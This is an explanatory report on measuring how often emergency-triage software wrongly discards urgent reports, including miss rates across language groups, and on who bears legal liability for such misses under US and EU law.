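The most direct way is to have people read a random sample of the discarded reports. The agency can then estimate roughly how many urgent reports the software missed. Readers will still miss callers who were in danger but said nothing to suggest it, so the agency also needs to find out what happened to people later. Neither method finds emergencies that nobody reported, which the agency can estimate only by modeling unreported incidents.

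### Why misses leave no label

A crew sent to a flooded house learns whether anyone was trapped, but if software discards the report, nobody goes and the agency never learns whether it was urgent. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) credits the term to Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), whose main example was bail. A court can see whether the defendants it released reoffended, but not what the detained ones would have done. Child-abuse hotlines have the same problem, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), because outcomes are known only for the calls that staff accept for investigation. In medicine the problem is called verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to a 1983 paper on tests whose accuracy doctors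 had checked only in selected patients.

An agency can't determine from the flagged reports alone whether it discarded urgent ones. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) proved this in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*. Two floods could produce identical flagged reports even if every discarded report was trivial in one flood and urgent in the other. Staff who read only the flagged reports couldn't tell which flood they were dealing with.

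An agency also can't compare miss rates between groups without knowing the outcomes of the reports it discarded. It can still compare the share of each group's reports that the software flags, and *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that this needs no outcomes. It could also use a model to guess the missing outcomes, but a model that can't read Amharic will guess wrongly about the same reports the filter got wrong.

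Triage does have one advantage over bail decisions, which is that somebody can usually find out whether the family in the flooded house was trapped. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

### Reading a random sample of discards

Suppose software discards 9,000 of 10,000 reports. Staff read 500 of the discards, chosen at random, and find that 5 are urgent. That is 1% of the sample, so about 90 of the 9,000 are probably urgent, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 29 to 209. At a minute per report, reading the sample takes a little over eight hours.

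Lawyers who use similar software to find relevant documents call this 1% "elusion", according to *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021). Low elusion doesn't guarantee high recall. If 410 of the flagged reports are urgent, recall is about 82%, with a range of 66% to 93% based on the interval for misses. With the same elusion, recall falls to about 50% if only 90 of the flagged reports are urgent.

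Sampling from all 10,000 reports would be much less useful. Vendors often cite a margin of error of 5 points, which *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) translates as "a random sample of size 385". If 5% of reports are urgent, that sample would contain only about 19 urgent ones, so the margin of error on an estimated recall of 82% would be about 17 points.

Finding no urgent reports in a sample of discards doesn't prove that there are none. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculate that if staff review 299 discards and find none urgent, the agency can be 95% confident that less than 1% of all its discards are urgent. In this flood, that still allows almost 90 misses. To rule out 9 or more misses with the same confidence, staff would have to read about 2,550 discards and find none urgent. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also proved that no valid method can do much better than random sampling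 here, even one that uses earlier findings to choose what to read next.

Small groups are the main difficulty. If 300 of the discards are in Haitian Creole, the sample of 500 contains about 17 of them. Even if none of the 17 is urgent, up to 16% of the group's discards, or 48 reports, could be. If the software flagged 12 urgent Creole reports, the group's miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 80%.

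The solution is to sample each group separately. For the same eight hours of work, staff could read 150 of the Creole discards and 350 of the other 8,700. If none of the 150 is urgent, there are probably at most 4 misses among the 300, because if there were 5, the chance that all of them were in the unread half would be only about 3%. This has two costs:

- The smaller sample from the other languages makes the interval for those misses about 17% wider.
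- The agency has to weight the results. Each Creole report that staff read represents 2 discards, and each of the others represents about 25.

An agency that checks ten languages has ten chances of a false all-clear. To be 95% confident about all ten at once, it needs to review 528 discards per language, instead of 299, without finding a mistake. If a language has only 300 discards, reading them all is simpler and takes five hours.

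To sample by language, the agency first has to know the language of each report. Language-identification software may fail on romanized or mixed messages, so reports whose language is uncertain should form their own group, with a large sample. Sampling by ethnicity is harder because a message usually doesn't show the sender's ethnicity. Using the sender's area as a substitute can hide a gap between ethnic groups. *Measuring Geographic Performance Disparities of Offensive Language Classifiers* (Lwowski, Rad and Rios, 2022) found that classifiers wrongly flagged African American English as offensive, yet the classifiers' performance across 15 US cities wasn't correlated with the cities' minority shares.

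Three mistakes can spoil a review like this:

- **Reading too few.** Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that people who evaluate their own system and publish only a best estimate have a reason to keep the sample small. If 1% of discards are urgent, a sample of 50 has a 61% chance of containing none, and the vendor can then report perfect recall. An interval would reveal that up to 5.8% of discards, or 523 reports, could still be urgent.
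- **Reusing the sample.** If engineers adjust the filter to catch the 5 urgent reports, those 500 discards can no longer show how well it works. The new version needs a fresh sample.
- **Trusting the readers completely.** If readers recognize only 80% of urgent reports, the estimate of 90 misses should be about 113.

The review also takes away some privacy, because staff read messages and listen to calls that nobody would otherwise have opened. But if staff do the review during the flood, they can send help to the five people they find.

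### Two real reviews of discarded reports

A review of Florida's child abuse hotline is a close human equivalent to checking the reports an AI discarded. *Florida Department of Children and Families Hotline Case Review* (Costello, 2016) describes a random sample of 41 reports that hotline staff had decided not to pass on for investigation. The reviewers judged 76% of these decisions correct and 15% wrong, and couldn't tell for the other 10%. With only 41 reports, the true share of wrong decisions could be anywhere from about 6% to 29%. Costello personally reviewed 39 of the 41, so there was little check on whether another expert would have agreed.

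The most useful thing the Florida reviewers did was listen to the recordings as well as read the written reports. One caller had mentioned a grandfather's dementia, but the hotline counselor left it out of the report. In another case, the counselor had copied the decision from a different report. An audit of AI triage that relies on the software's own transcripts or summaries would miss errors like these.

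A much larger audit checks whether the police in England and Wales record the crimes people report to them. *How effectively do the police record crime?*, a report by the police inspectorate HMICFRS, estimates that forces recorded 94.8% of reported crime in 2023–25, up from 80.5% in 2014. About 285,000 crimes still went unrecorded in the year to March 2025.

In the audit described in HMICFRS's *Victim service assessment* (2021), auditors draw random samples large enough to estimate each force's accuracy to within about 5 percentage points for violent crime, sexual offences and everything else. They review at least 100 reports of each type, and an expert from another force checks their decisions. They oversample violent and sexual offences, then weight the results to correct for this. An agency would do the same for reports from a small language group.

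The main sample of incident logs, however, covers only those opened under codes likely to involve a crime. HMICFRS's *Crime data integrity inspections* acknowledges that the true number of unrecorded crimes may therefore be higher. Auditors separately check 50 incidents per force that officers closed as antisocial behavior against a person. Forces had recorded only 51.9% of the crimes in those incidents. A triage audit should likewise include categories where nobody expects an emergency, such as noise complaints and duplicates.

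These audits probably help keep standards up. The inspectorate found that crime records gradually became less accurate after an earlier auditor stopped checking them in 2004.

### Linking reports to later records

An agency can't find some of its mistakes by rereading the reports. If a man having a heart attack says he has indigestion, a reviewer would probably agree with the decision to send him to a nurse line. To find such cases, the agency has to match calls to hospital, death or rescue records.

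*Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19* (Marincowitz, Stone and colleagues, 2022) reports what happened to 40,261 adults in northern England who called NHS 111, a health advice line, in spring 2020. Call advisers without medical training assessed them using scripted decision software. Within 30 days, 1,200 of the callers had died or needed organ support. The advisers had told 310 of these callers to look after themselves or wait for a non-urgent assessment, a miss rate of 26%.

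Of the callers told to stay home or wait, 98.7% came to no serious harm. Some of the 310 who were seriously harmed may have been well enough to stay home when they called and got worse later. If only deaths and organ support within three days are counted, the miss rate is 19%.

Among callers who became seriously ill, the odds of having been missed were 1.8 times as high for people who had called twice as for those who had called once, and 4 times as high for people who had called three or more times. An agency can look for repeat calls in its own logs without hospital data. But a low rate of repeat calls from one group doesn't show that few of its reports were missed, since people who struggled to make themselves understood may not have tried again.

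The study couldn't analyze misses by ethnicity because ethnicity was unknown for 22% of all callers and 34% of those who died or needed organ support. Gaps like this can badly distort a comparison between groups. Suppose an agency knows of 30 urgent reports in Creole and missed 6 of them, or 20%. It also missed 10 urgent reports whose language wasn't recorded because nobody spoke to the senders. If all 10 were in Creole, the agency missed 16 of 40, or 40%. It should publish both figures or contact the 10 senders.

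*Accuracy of emergency medical service telephone triage of need for an ambulance* (Marincowitz, Stone and colleagues, 2022) examined calls to 999 in the same region. Of 2,000 callers who weren't sent an ambulance, 70 died or needed organ support. They were only 5% of everyone with such an outcome, but the service had sent ambulances to 84% of callers. To protect privacy, the researchers withheld small counts, including most of those for ethnic minorities. The published percentages imply that, among seriously ill patients, dispatchers missed about 7 of 79 from all recorded minorities combined (9%), compared with 43 of 952 white patients (4.5%). The difference could well be due to chance, and it isn't adjusted for age, which matters because younger patients were more likely to be missed. Pooling several years or regions would show more clearly whether minority patients are missed more often,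 without identifying anyone.

Linking records requires names or identity numbers, which is the method's main privacy drawback. In both studies, a national data body matched the records and gave the researchers coded identities. Patients could opt out. The method leaves out anyone the data body can't trace, which may include tourists and people without legal status.

A search for wrongly discarded reports can also miss people who hung up. *Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111 who end the call* found that about 10% of callers in Bradford hung up before anyone assessed them. Of their later visits to emergency departments, 80% were for problems that needed emergency care, close to the 85% for assessed callers. For these problems, callers who hung up arrived a median of 10 hours after the call, compared with 8 hours for assessed callers.

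Checking only the calls whose priority someone already doubted brings back the selective labels problem. *Revision of the Protocol of the Telephone Triage System in Tokyo, Japan* describes 1,547 calls that staff had upgraded to the most urgent category. Eight of the patients were severely ill, and the researchers used their cases to pick four codes that might need a higher priority. This is a sensible use of hospital data, but it can't find severely ill patients whose calls nobody upgraded.

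A randomized trial in Washington, DC, gives better evidence about a nurse line. For each eligible 911 call, the call taker's computer chose at random whether to offer a nurse as well as the usual response. According to The Lab @ DC's *Can nurses at the 911 call center improve care?*, ambulance dispatches fell by 41 percentage points. Among callers on Medicaid, the public insurance program for low-income people, the share who visited an emergency department within a day fell from 29.5% to 25.1%. Wilson, Johnson and Hatzimasoura (2024) published the trial as *A Randomized Controlled Trial Evaluating the Effects of Nurse-led Triage*.

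Seattle could copy this design to measure the effects of its AI prompts. But the main DC results measure how much care people used, not how many emergencies the nurses missed. The Medicaid records also covered only about half of callers. With 6,053 callers, the trial was too small to detect a modest rise in rare harms. For example, if 15 of about 3,000 callers came to serious harm with the usual response and 23 of about 3,000 did with the nurse line, the difference could easily be due to chance.

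### Comparing two channels

An agency can estimate how many households it missed with capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate how many animals live in an area. Suppose that after a flood, an agency lists 120 households in danger from phone calls and 80 from online posts, with 48 on both lists. The phone list included 48 of the 80 online households, or 60%. If it also included 60% of all households in danger, there were 200 in total. The two lists together cover 152 of them, so the agency missed the other 48.

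The calculation works only if being on one list doesn't affect a household's chance of being on the other. Both channels often miss the same people. If another 50 households had no power or signal, the three counts would stay the same, but the true total would be 250 and the number missed by both would be 98.

The Copenhagen recordings from 2014 show how large this error can be. The software recognized 772 cardiac arrests and dispatchers recognized 665, including 655 that the software also recognized. From these counts, capture-recapture would estimate a total of 784 arrests, with 2 missed by both, but there were actually 918, and both missed 136.

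The estimate can also be too high. During Hurricane Harvey, many people went online because they couldn't get through to 911. If that cut the overlap in the example from 48 households to 24, the estimate would double to 400. If staff recognized only 40 of the 48 shared households, the estimate would rise from 200 to 240. For a small language group with 12 households on one list, 8 on the other and 4 on both, the estimate is 24. One fewer match would raise it to 32.

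Capture-recapture is therefore best used as an inexpensive warning that some reports were missed. Matching requires addresses or phone numbers from both channels, which compromises the privacy of people who posted under a false name. The agency also has to match households whose language nobody recorded, and report their results separately. None of the Harvey studies did this.

### Test messages and paired scripts

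An agency can also test the software with pairs of reports that it knows are urgent or not, where the two versions differ only in language or another detail. Suppose staff write 200 urgent messages, each in both English and Spanish, and the software flags 12 only in English and 3 only in Spanish. Recall is then 4.5 points higher in English, and a split as uneven as 12 to 3 would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. Pairing makes such a small test possible because both versions describe the same emergency. Lwowski and colleagues used about 900 to 1,000 unpaired posts per city and could reliably detect only accuracy gaps of about 5 points or more.

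The paired audit of police calls by Guey and colleagues is a good template for the scripts. An interpreter replaced the street names and institutions in the Mandarin versions with Chinese ones, and both versions in a pair had the same opening and closing phrases. The team left out calls that a model refused to rate and reported refusals separately. An agency should count a refusal as a miss unless the system sends such calls to a person.

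Tests with scripted reports need no personal data, and the tester always knows which group each script represents. They can cover a language in which the agency receives only a few real reports a year. But they don't measure how often the software misses real people in a group. Scripts sent straight to a model also can't reveal faults in the agency's phone line, speech recognition or queue. Volunteers with different accents could test those by calling the real system on a quiet day, with a supervisor ready to stop any dispatch.

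### Running the software silently first

In a silent trial, software scores live reports but nobody sees the scores. Dispatchers handle every report as usual, so the agency can learn what happened to people whose reports the software would have discarded. This largely solves the selective labels problem for the new software, but not for reports that dispatchers themselves miss. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes statistical methods for judging a new system from past human decisions. Agencies can usually run a silent trial, but these methods are useful when they can't.

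The hidden alerts in the Copenhagen trial and Seattle's early use of AI on completed calls were partial versions of this. Seattle's fire department has published no miss rates from that early use.

The length of a silent trial should depend on how many urgent reports the smallest group sends. An agency needs around 62 urgent reports from a group to measure a recall of about 80% to within 10 points. Collecting that many takes about three months if the group sends 20 a month, but more than two and a half years if it sends 2. For smaller groups, paired scripts are the only practical test before launch.

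Dispatchers can note each caller's language during the trial, which avoids the gaps that spoiled the ethnicity data in England. The software processes calls from people who get no benefit from it, which intrudes on their privacy, so the agency should tell the public about the trial and delete the scores afterward. Dispatchers don't see the software's suggestions in a silent trial, so finding out how they react to them takes a randomized trial like Copenhagen's or Washington's.

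### The least an agency should publish

One small table would cover the basics. This one is for the invented flood, assuming that staff sampled the Creole discards separately:

| | Other languages | Haitian Creole |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 9,670 | 330 |
| Reports flagged | 970 | 30 |
| Urgent reports among those flagged | 398 | 12 |
| Discards that staff read | 350 of 8,700 | 150 of 300 |
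| Urgent reports among those read | 3 | 2 |
| Estimated misses (95% interval) | 75 (15 to 216) | 4 (2 to 11) |
| Estimated recall | 84% (65% to 96%) | 75% (52% to 86%) |

The intervals overlap, so these figures don't prove that the software serves Creole speakers worse. They suggest that it misses no more than about half of their urgent reports. The sample with only 17 Creole discards couldn't rule out a miss rate of 80%. Reports with no recorded language need their own column.

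An agency that transfers callers to a nurse line should also report how many it transferred, how many of those callers died or were admitted to hospital within three days, and how many it couldn't trace. It should include the software version and the cutoff, since changing either makes the old figures unreliable.

An agency should not name a worst-served group each month, because which group ranks last can change by chance. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested a common fairness fix on US census data. When the fix made things worse for some subgroup, the worst-off subgroup changed 73% of the time. But rerunning the original model with different random settings also changed the worst-off subgroup 58% of the time. Tomar left out groups with fewer than 25 people. For recall, even 25 urgent reports leave a margin of error of about 16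 percentage points, so an agency should combine data from several months or neighboring counties before it publishes a figure for a small group.

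## Who pays when a report is missed?

The person in danger suffers first and usually suffers the most. Courts, contracts and insurance can shift some of the financial cost to the agency, its contractor or the software maker, but only if someone discovers that the report was missed and can connect this to the harm. In the United States, shifting the cost mostly requires proving that a city or its contractor was careless. In the European Union, claiming compensation from the software maker will become easier from 9 December 2026.

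### Where each cost falls

| Cost | Who bears it first | Who may pay in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Injury or death | The person and their family | City, contractor or software maker, through damages |
| Hours of waiting | The person and whoever stays with them | The contractor, if its contract penalizes delay |
| Private rescue | Neighbors and volunteers | Usually nobody else |
| Lost trust | People who hesitate to call next time | Usually nobody else |
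| Blame | The dispatcher heard on the recording | Managers, if an inquiry looks further |
| Lawyers and damages | City, contractor or software maker | Insurers, and then taxpayers and customers |

When first responders don't come, bystanders may take on risk themselves, as they did in one case that didn't involve AI. In 2020, 16-year-old Antonio Mays Jr. was shot in a Seattle protest zone that first responders wouldn't enter. Witnesses drove him out to look for paramedics, and an ambulance drove away when they tried to flag it down, according to Newsday (2026). They took about 24 minutes to reach medics. In January 2026, a jury ordered the city to pay more than $30 million for his death, but the lawsuit wasn't about the risk the witnesses took.

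The share of the cost that falls on the agency can affect whom it misses. In the earlier example, the cutoff was 0.1% because reading a report took 1 minute and avoiding a miss was worth 1,000 minutes. Suppose only 5% of the cost of a miss reaches the agency's budget. If the agency considered only that share, it would value avoiding a miss at 50 minutes and raise the cutoff to 2%. If people in group B were also a fifth as likely as others to win compensation, perhaps because they couldn't find a lawyer who spoke their language, the cutoff for B would be 10%.

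There is no evidence that any agency sets cutoffs this way, and dispatchers have better reasons than avoiding lawsuits to care about callers. But budget pressure would push an agency toward missing more people, especially those least able to sue.

### When does a US city owe a caller anything?

In many US states, a person suing a city has to get past the public duty doctrine. Under this rule, a duty that the government owes to the public in general doesn't entitle any one person to damages. Washington State recognizes four exceptions:

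- **Legislative intent:** a law was meant to protect a particular group of people.
- **Failure to enforce:** officials knew that someone was breaking a law and didn't take the action it required.
- **Rescue:** officials began helping someone and did it carelessly.
- **Special relationship:** an official gave someone a specific assurance, and they relied on it.

In *Norg v. City of Seattle* (2023), the Washington Supreme Court made the doctrine much less of an obstacle to claims about 911 calls. Delaura Norg called in 2017 because her husband was having a heart attack. The nearest fire station was three blocks away, but the crews assumed the call came from a nursing home and went there instead. They reached him after about 16 minutes. He survived, allegedly with brain damage.

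The court ruled that the doctrine covers only duties created by statutes or ordinances. Once the city had begun responding to the call, it owed the Norgs the same reasonable care that a private ambulance company would, so the Norgs didn't need an exception to the doctrine. The court did not decide whether the city had been careless or whether the delay had caused the injuries.

The court distinguished an earlier case, *Cummins v. Lewis County* (2006), in which a man reported a medical emergency, gave his address and hung up before the dispatcher responded. The dispatcher suspected a prank and sent a police officer instead of medics, and the man died. The county owed him no duty. Delaura Norg, by contrast, stayed on the line for more than 15 minutes, and a dispatcher told her that help was coming.

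Justice Madsen argued in her dissent that a city owes the same duty to everyone who dials 911 and, unlike a private company, can't turn callers away. She thought the majority had created "virtually limitless liability". Her point that cities can't choose their callers is strong, but a caller who has been told to wait for an ambulance also has no choice.

The two cases suggest that the less contact people have with an agency, the weaker their claims are. A caller whom a dispatcher transfers to a nurse is in a similar position to Norg. Someone whose online plea is discarded by a filter has had even less contact than Cummins. An agency might therefore be least liable for the most automated misses. Courts have not settled whether an AI call taker that says "help is on the way" commits the city as a dispatcher's promise would, and courts in other states can reach different answers.

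### Immunity for 911 centers and their suppliers

Even where there is a duty, an immunity law can block the claim. Washington State Legislature's *RCW 38.52.550* protects phone companies that provide emergency communications systems and businesses that supply database information to 911 staff. They are liable for the design, maintenance and provision of those systems only if they commit gross negligence, which is much harder to prove than an ordinary mistake, or wanton or willful misconduct. *RCW 38.60.060* (2023) similarly protects 911 call takers, their supervisors and their centers, and mental health crisis line staff, for certain acts.

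It is unclear whether the first law protects a company like Corti, whose software analyzes calls but doesn't carry them. Corti could argue that it helps provide a 911 system, and an injured caller could reply that Corti is neither a phone company nor a supplier of database information.

Federal law explicitly covers vendors but may add little to their protection. The *Next Generation 9–1–1 Advancement Act of 2012* gives 911 centers and their vendors immunity for modern 911 services, to the extent set by the *Wireless Communications and Public Safety Act of 1999*. The 1999 law requires that they have at least as much protection as they would for traditional 911 calls. If a state gives vendors no protection for traditional calls, this rule gives them none for newer services.

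The case for immunity rests partly on insurance costs. A 1990s bill in the Washington State Legislature stated that these were rising for some counties' 911 centers and that immunity could reduce them. That would leave more money for dispatchers. But when the insurer no longer has to cover an injury, the patient's family bears the cost instead.

### The Pamela Hogan case

On 8 April 2022, Pamela Hogan, 71, called 911 with knee pain so severe she couldn't get out of bed. In *10-hour ambulance delay puts Seattle's 911 call triage under scrutiny*, Beekman used recordings and court documents to reconstruct what happened next. A dispatcher transferred her to the nurse line, where a nurse ordered an ambulance and recommended care within four hours. Nobody told Hogan about the likely wait until she called back.

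She called 911 four more times that evening. When she mentioned her congestive heart failure, a dispatcher replied, "We're not going to play that game." After ten hours, an ambulance crew reached her building but left within three minutes without finding her. Six weeks later, she was found dead beside her bed.

Her estate sued Seattle and AMR, which ran both the nurse line and the ambulance, for wrongful death. It alleged gross negligence, which would matter if either defendant claimed immunity. The main dispute was over whether the delay had killed her:

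- The medical examiner put her death on 9 April, and her apartment showed no sign of activity after the 911 calls. The estate's experts said that lying immobile had probably worsened her heart condition.
- Phone records show calls from her phone to a bank and a clinic on 10 April, which suggests she was still alive. There was no autopsy, and the probable cause of death was heart disease, not the knee problem she had called about.

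The phone records are stronger evidence against the claim that the ten-hour wait itself killed her than against the claim that she died because she never got the care she asked for.

Beekman's *AMR settles wrongful death lawsuit over Seattle woman's 10-hour ambulance wait* reports that Judge David Keenan refused to dismiss the case because the facts were still in dispute. Keenan found that the city owed Hogan a duty of care, and he declined to rule out its responsibility for its contractor's actions. Other cities that outsource triage may therefore still be liable for what their contractors do.

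The estate dropped its claims against the city in summer 2026, before the trial planned for September, and settled with AMR a few hours later, so no jury decided whether anyone had been careless. AMR also paid for the city's defense, so the lawsuit cost Seattle taxpayers nothing. Washington's cities must disclose their settlements, but this one was confidential because the city was no longer a defendant. Peter Mullenix, a malpractice attorney, said the timing might have been "legal gamesmanship". Law professor Steve Calandrillo said private settlements compensate victims without an expensive trial, but can also hide a danger that others could fix.

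Hogan's case shows how a court handles a caller's diversion to a nurse line, but it isn't an example of harm by AI. None of the reported claims in the lawsuit involve the software, and the fire department says Seattle's live AI prompts began in December 2023, about 20 months after her calls.

Incident databases can make it unclear whether an AI was in use when harm occurred. *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, says the AI contributed to delayed responses and "at least one wrongful death lawsuit". It classifies the case as harm that has already happened and lists the type of harm as death. The entry doesn't name Hogan, but hers is the only such lawsuit in the Seattle Times coverage of the nurse line. Anyone who counts entries like this one to measure harm by AI should first check the timing.

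### Proving what an unseen prompt caused

Someone harmed after December 2023 who wanted to sue Corti over a prompt would have to show that the prompt appeared, that the dispatcher would otherwise have sent an ambulance, that the ambulance would have arrived sooner, and that its earlier arrival would have prevented the harm.

The second step alone could defeat many claims. Even if the prompts caused Seattle's entire 32% increase in transfers, only 32 of every 132 transferred callers, or 24%, were transferred because of a prompt. A civil claimant usually has to show a probability above 50%, so the average transferred caller would fail. The probability is higher for callers whose dispatcher saw a prompt. The log of prompts is therefore crucial evidence, but it helps only families who know that the software exists.

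A claim against the city could avoid this problem, because the city may be liable for a careless transfer whether or not software suggested it. The 2019 memo that warned the department about bias could also help a caller show that the city knew of the risk.

The last step is difficult even without AI. Seattle is appealing the Mays verdict partly on the grounds that he had only a 5% to 10% chance of survival, whatever care he got, according to FireRescue1's *Seattle appeals $30.5M verdict over EMS response in CHOP shooting death* (2026). Some US courts allow damages for a lost chance of survival, so a low chance doesn't always rule them out.

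The death of William Yurek is a closer comparison to a software error, because bad data delayed his care. In 2021, medics waited outside his home for the police because a warning about a previous tenant was still attached to the address. Fortune (2023) reported that Seattle paid his family $1.86 million. Experts for the family put his chance of survival without the delay at 25%, according to KUOW, and the city argued that it was lower. The city now deletes such warnings after 365 days unless someone reviews and renews them, according to KTVZ's *Seattle to pay nearly $2M in man's death*. It changed the rule before settling, so the lawsuit may well have helped bring about the change. The family could point to a specific, visible warning, which someone harmed by a prompt might not be able to do.

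Under a contract with penalties, a city can charge for a late ambulance without showing that anyone was hurt. AMR once had to reach 90% of Seattle's less urgent patients within an hour, and the city assessed it almost $1.4 million in penalties for delays in 2021. After the 2022 exemption, AMR no longer paid for delays to patients like Hogan. In 2025, more than 4,600 rides were exempt.

Beekman, in *Seattle patient's 10-hour wait for ambulance raises concerns about 911 triage systems*, found that Vancouver, Washington, also uses AMR but keeps time limits and penalties for ambulances that nurses order. Seattle exempts these ambulances so that the sickest patients can be reached first, but a limit based on the nurse's own recommendation, which was four hours in Hogan's case, would still allow that. Penalties go to the city, so they discourage delay but don't compensate patients.

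### Europe's new rules for software makers

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), explicitly treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer strictly liable for defects, meaning that no proof of carelessness is needed. It covers products first sold or put into use after 8 December 2026 (the original text said 9 December, corrected in May 2026). Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules.

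Suppose the woman in the flooded house lives in the EU and her father dies because new commercial software dropped the words "oxygen machine". A claim would work roughly like this:

1. She presents enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as the transcript and test results, with protection for trade secrets.
2. She has to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them. But if the maker doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the software was defective.
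3. If a defect is established and the harm is typical of it, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm.
4. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect, a causal link or both, as long as she shows that what it presumes is likely.
5. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The maker can't reduce what it owes her by blaming the dispatcher for not checking the translation. A contract with the agency can't limit her claim either.

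This is much better for an injured person than having to explain how a model works, but she still has to know, or at least suspect, that software was involved. The maker can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The directive also doesn't cover free, open-source software developed outside a business, which could exclude tools that volunteers build during a flood.

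It is also uncertain whether a single miss makes triage software defective. The test is whether the product is as safe as people are entitled to expect, and no one can expect software never to miss a report. But when a product is meant to prevent harm, courts have to take into account any failure to prevent it. According to the introductory notes of the *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), discrimination alone should not trigger liability, so unequal miss rates don't create a claim by themselves. However, someone injured by a miss could use those rates as evidence that the software was unsafe if, for example, it missed 40% of reports in her language and 10% in others.

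The directive is aimed at makers and sellers, so it usually won't help someone who says an agency used good software carelessly. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help with fault-based claims, including those against organizations that use AI. It would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, a presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so these claims still depend on each country's law.

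### Does the human in the loop take the blame?

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they only partly control. Elish argued that, just as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver, the human operator of an automated system can end up protecting the technology and the company behind it from blame.

Seattle's arrangement carries this risk. After a bad transfer, the fire department and Corti could both truthfully say that the dispatcher chose to make it. But the dispatcher didn't design the prompt, choose its cutoff or exempt the ambulance from time limits. Immunity might protect dispatchers from paying damages, but it wouldn't protect them from discipline or guilt.

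Hogan's calls show that this can happen without AI. City officials had agreed to a contract with no limit on the wait for AMR's ambulance. The dispatcher who told Hogan he wasn't going to play that game couldn't make it come any faster, although he sounds the most culpable. He could still have asked about her heart failure, and experts told Beekman that dispatchers should reassess patients each time they call.

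The reply to Elish is that callers need someone with the authority to reject a bad AI suggestion. Emily Brice of Northwest Health Law Advocates told Beekman that a human should make the final decision about care, but warned that incentives to agree with the AI could weaken this protection.

Both arguments are right, because the authority to decide doesn't have to come with all the blame. A dispatcher should answer for ignoring what a caller plainly said. The agency should answer for giving that dispatcher 68 seconds per call, and the software maker for a prompt that was predictably wrong. Dispatchers can keep the final decision without taking most of the blame only if there is a record of what the software showed them and how long they had to consider it.

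### Fault, strict liability or a fund

| | Fault liability | Strict liability for the maker | No-fault fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets paid | People who can prove carelessness and causation | People who can prove, or have a court presume, a defect and causation | Anyone whose harm meets the fund's criteria |
| Who pays | Agency, contractor or maker, and their insurers | The maker and its insurer, and then its customers | Whoever contributes to the fund |
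| Likely good effect | More careful procedures | Better testing before sale | More openness about mistakes |
| Likely bad effect | Agencies avoid creating evidence of misses | More false alarms, higher prices | Little reason to improve if everyone pays a flat fee |

No study has compared the three for AI triage, so these effects are predictions from incentives. The most worrying is that fault liability could discourage agencies from reading the reports they discarded. An agency that finds 90 probable misses has helped future callers, but it has also created evidence for lawsuits. Strict liability puts pressure on the company that can fix the software. The company might respond by lowering the cutoff so that the software flags nearly everything, leaving the agency to sort the reports.

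A no-fault fund would compensate the most people, particularly if the agency looked for victims by linking calls to hospital and death records instead of waiting for victims to hire lawyers. The EU directive lets countries use compensation schemes, preferably not publicly funded, when victims can't recover from anyone liable for a defective product. Some EU countries already compensate people harmed by medicines that weren't defective.

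An obvious objection to the fund is its cost, but if the harm is real, somebody is already bearing that cost. Seattle transfers about 8,000 callers a year to its nurse line. If 1 in 1,000 qualified and the fund paid each of them $500,000, it would need $4 million a year, about 15 times the $260,000 the city pays Corti.

The best design is probably a fund that agencies, contractors and software makers all pay into, and that leaves the right to sue for gross negligence in place. Basing contributions on the number of misses would reward improvement but also punish agencies that search for misses. An independent auditor should therefore count them, and an agency that refuses an audit should pay the highest rate. The fund would also have to accept claims from people the agency has no record of, or it would pay nothing to those who never managed to report their emergencies.

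## What do the rules require, and which proposals would reduce unequal misses?

Neither the EU's AI Act nor US federal policy on AI sets a maximum miss rate for emergency triage or requires agencies to publish miss rates by group. The EU's main duties for this kind of software don't apply until December 2027, and the US policy binds federal agencies but not local 911 centers. The strongest proposals are to test the software in local languages before buying it and to have discarded reports independently audited. Telling callers about the AI costs little, but it mainly helps people find out afterward that their report was missed.

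### The EU's rules and when they start

The EU's 2024 AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, many of which Annex III lists by use. Point 5(d) covers AI intended to "evaluate and classify emergency calls by natural persons", to dispatch emergency services or set priorities for dispatching them, or to triage emergency patients.

These duties were to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards that makers can follow.

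Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, shows that the duties apply to systems already in use only if their design changes significantly. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A public emergency center that buys triage software in November 2027 could therefore use it unchanged for more than two and a half years before the duties apply.

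Two relevant duties already apply in the EU. Makers and users of AI must help their staff understand it. Under Article 50, makers of AI that interacts directly with people must also ensure those people know it is AI, unless this is obvious. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the Article 50 duties have applied since 2 August 2026. In the EU, an agent like the one in New Orleans would have to identify itself as AI, unless its artificial voice made this obvious. Article 50 would not require this of software like Seattle's, which only prompts the dispatcher.

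### Does the AI Act cover a social media filter?

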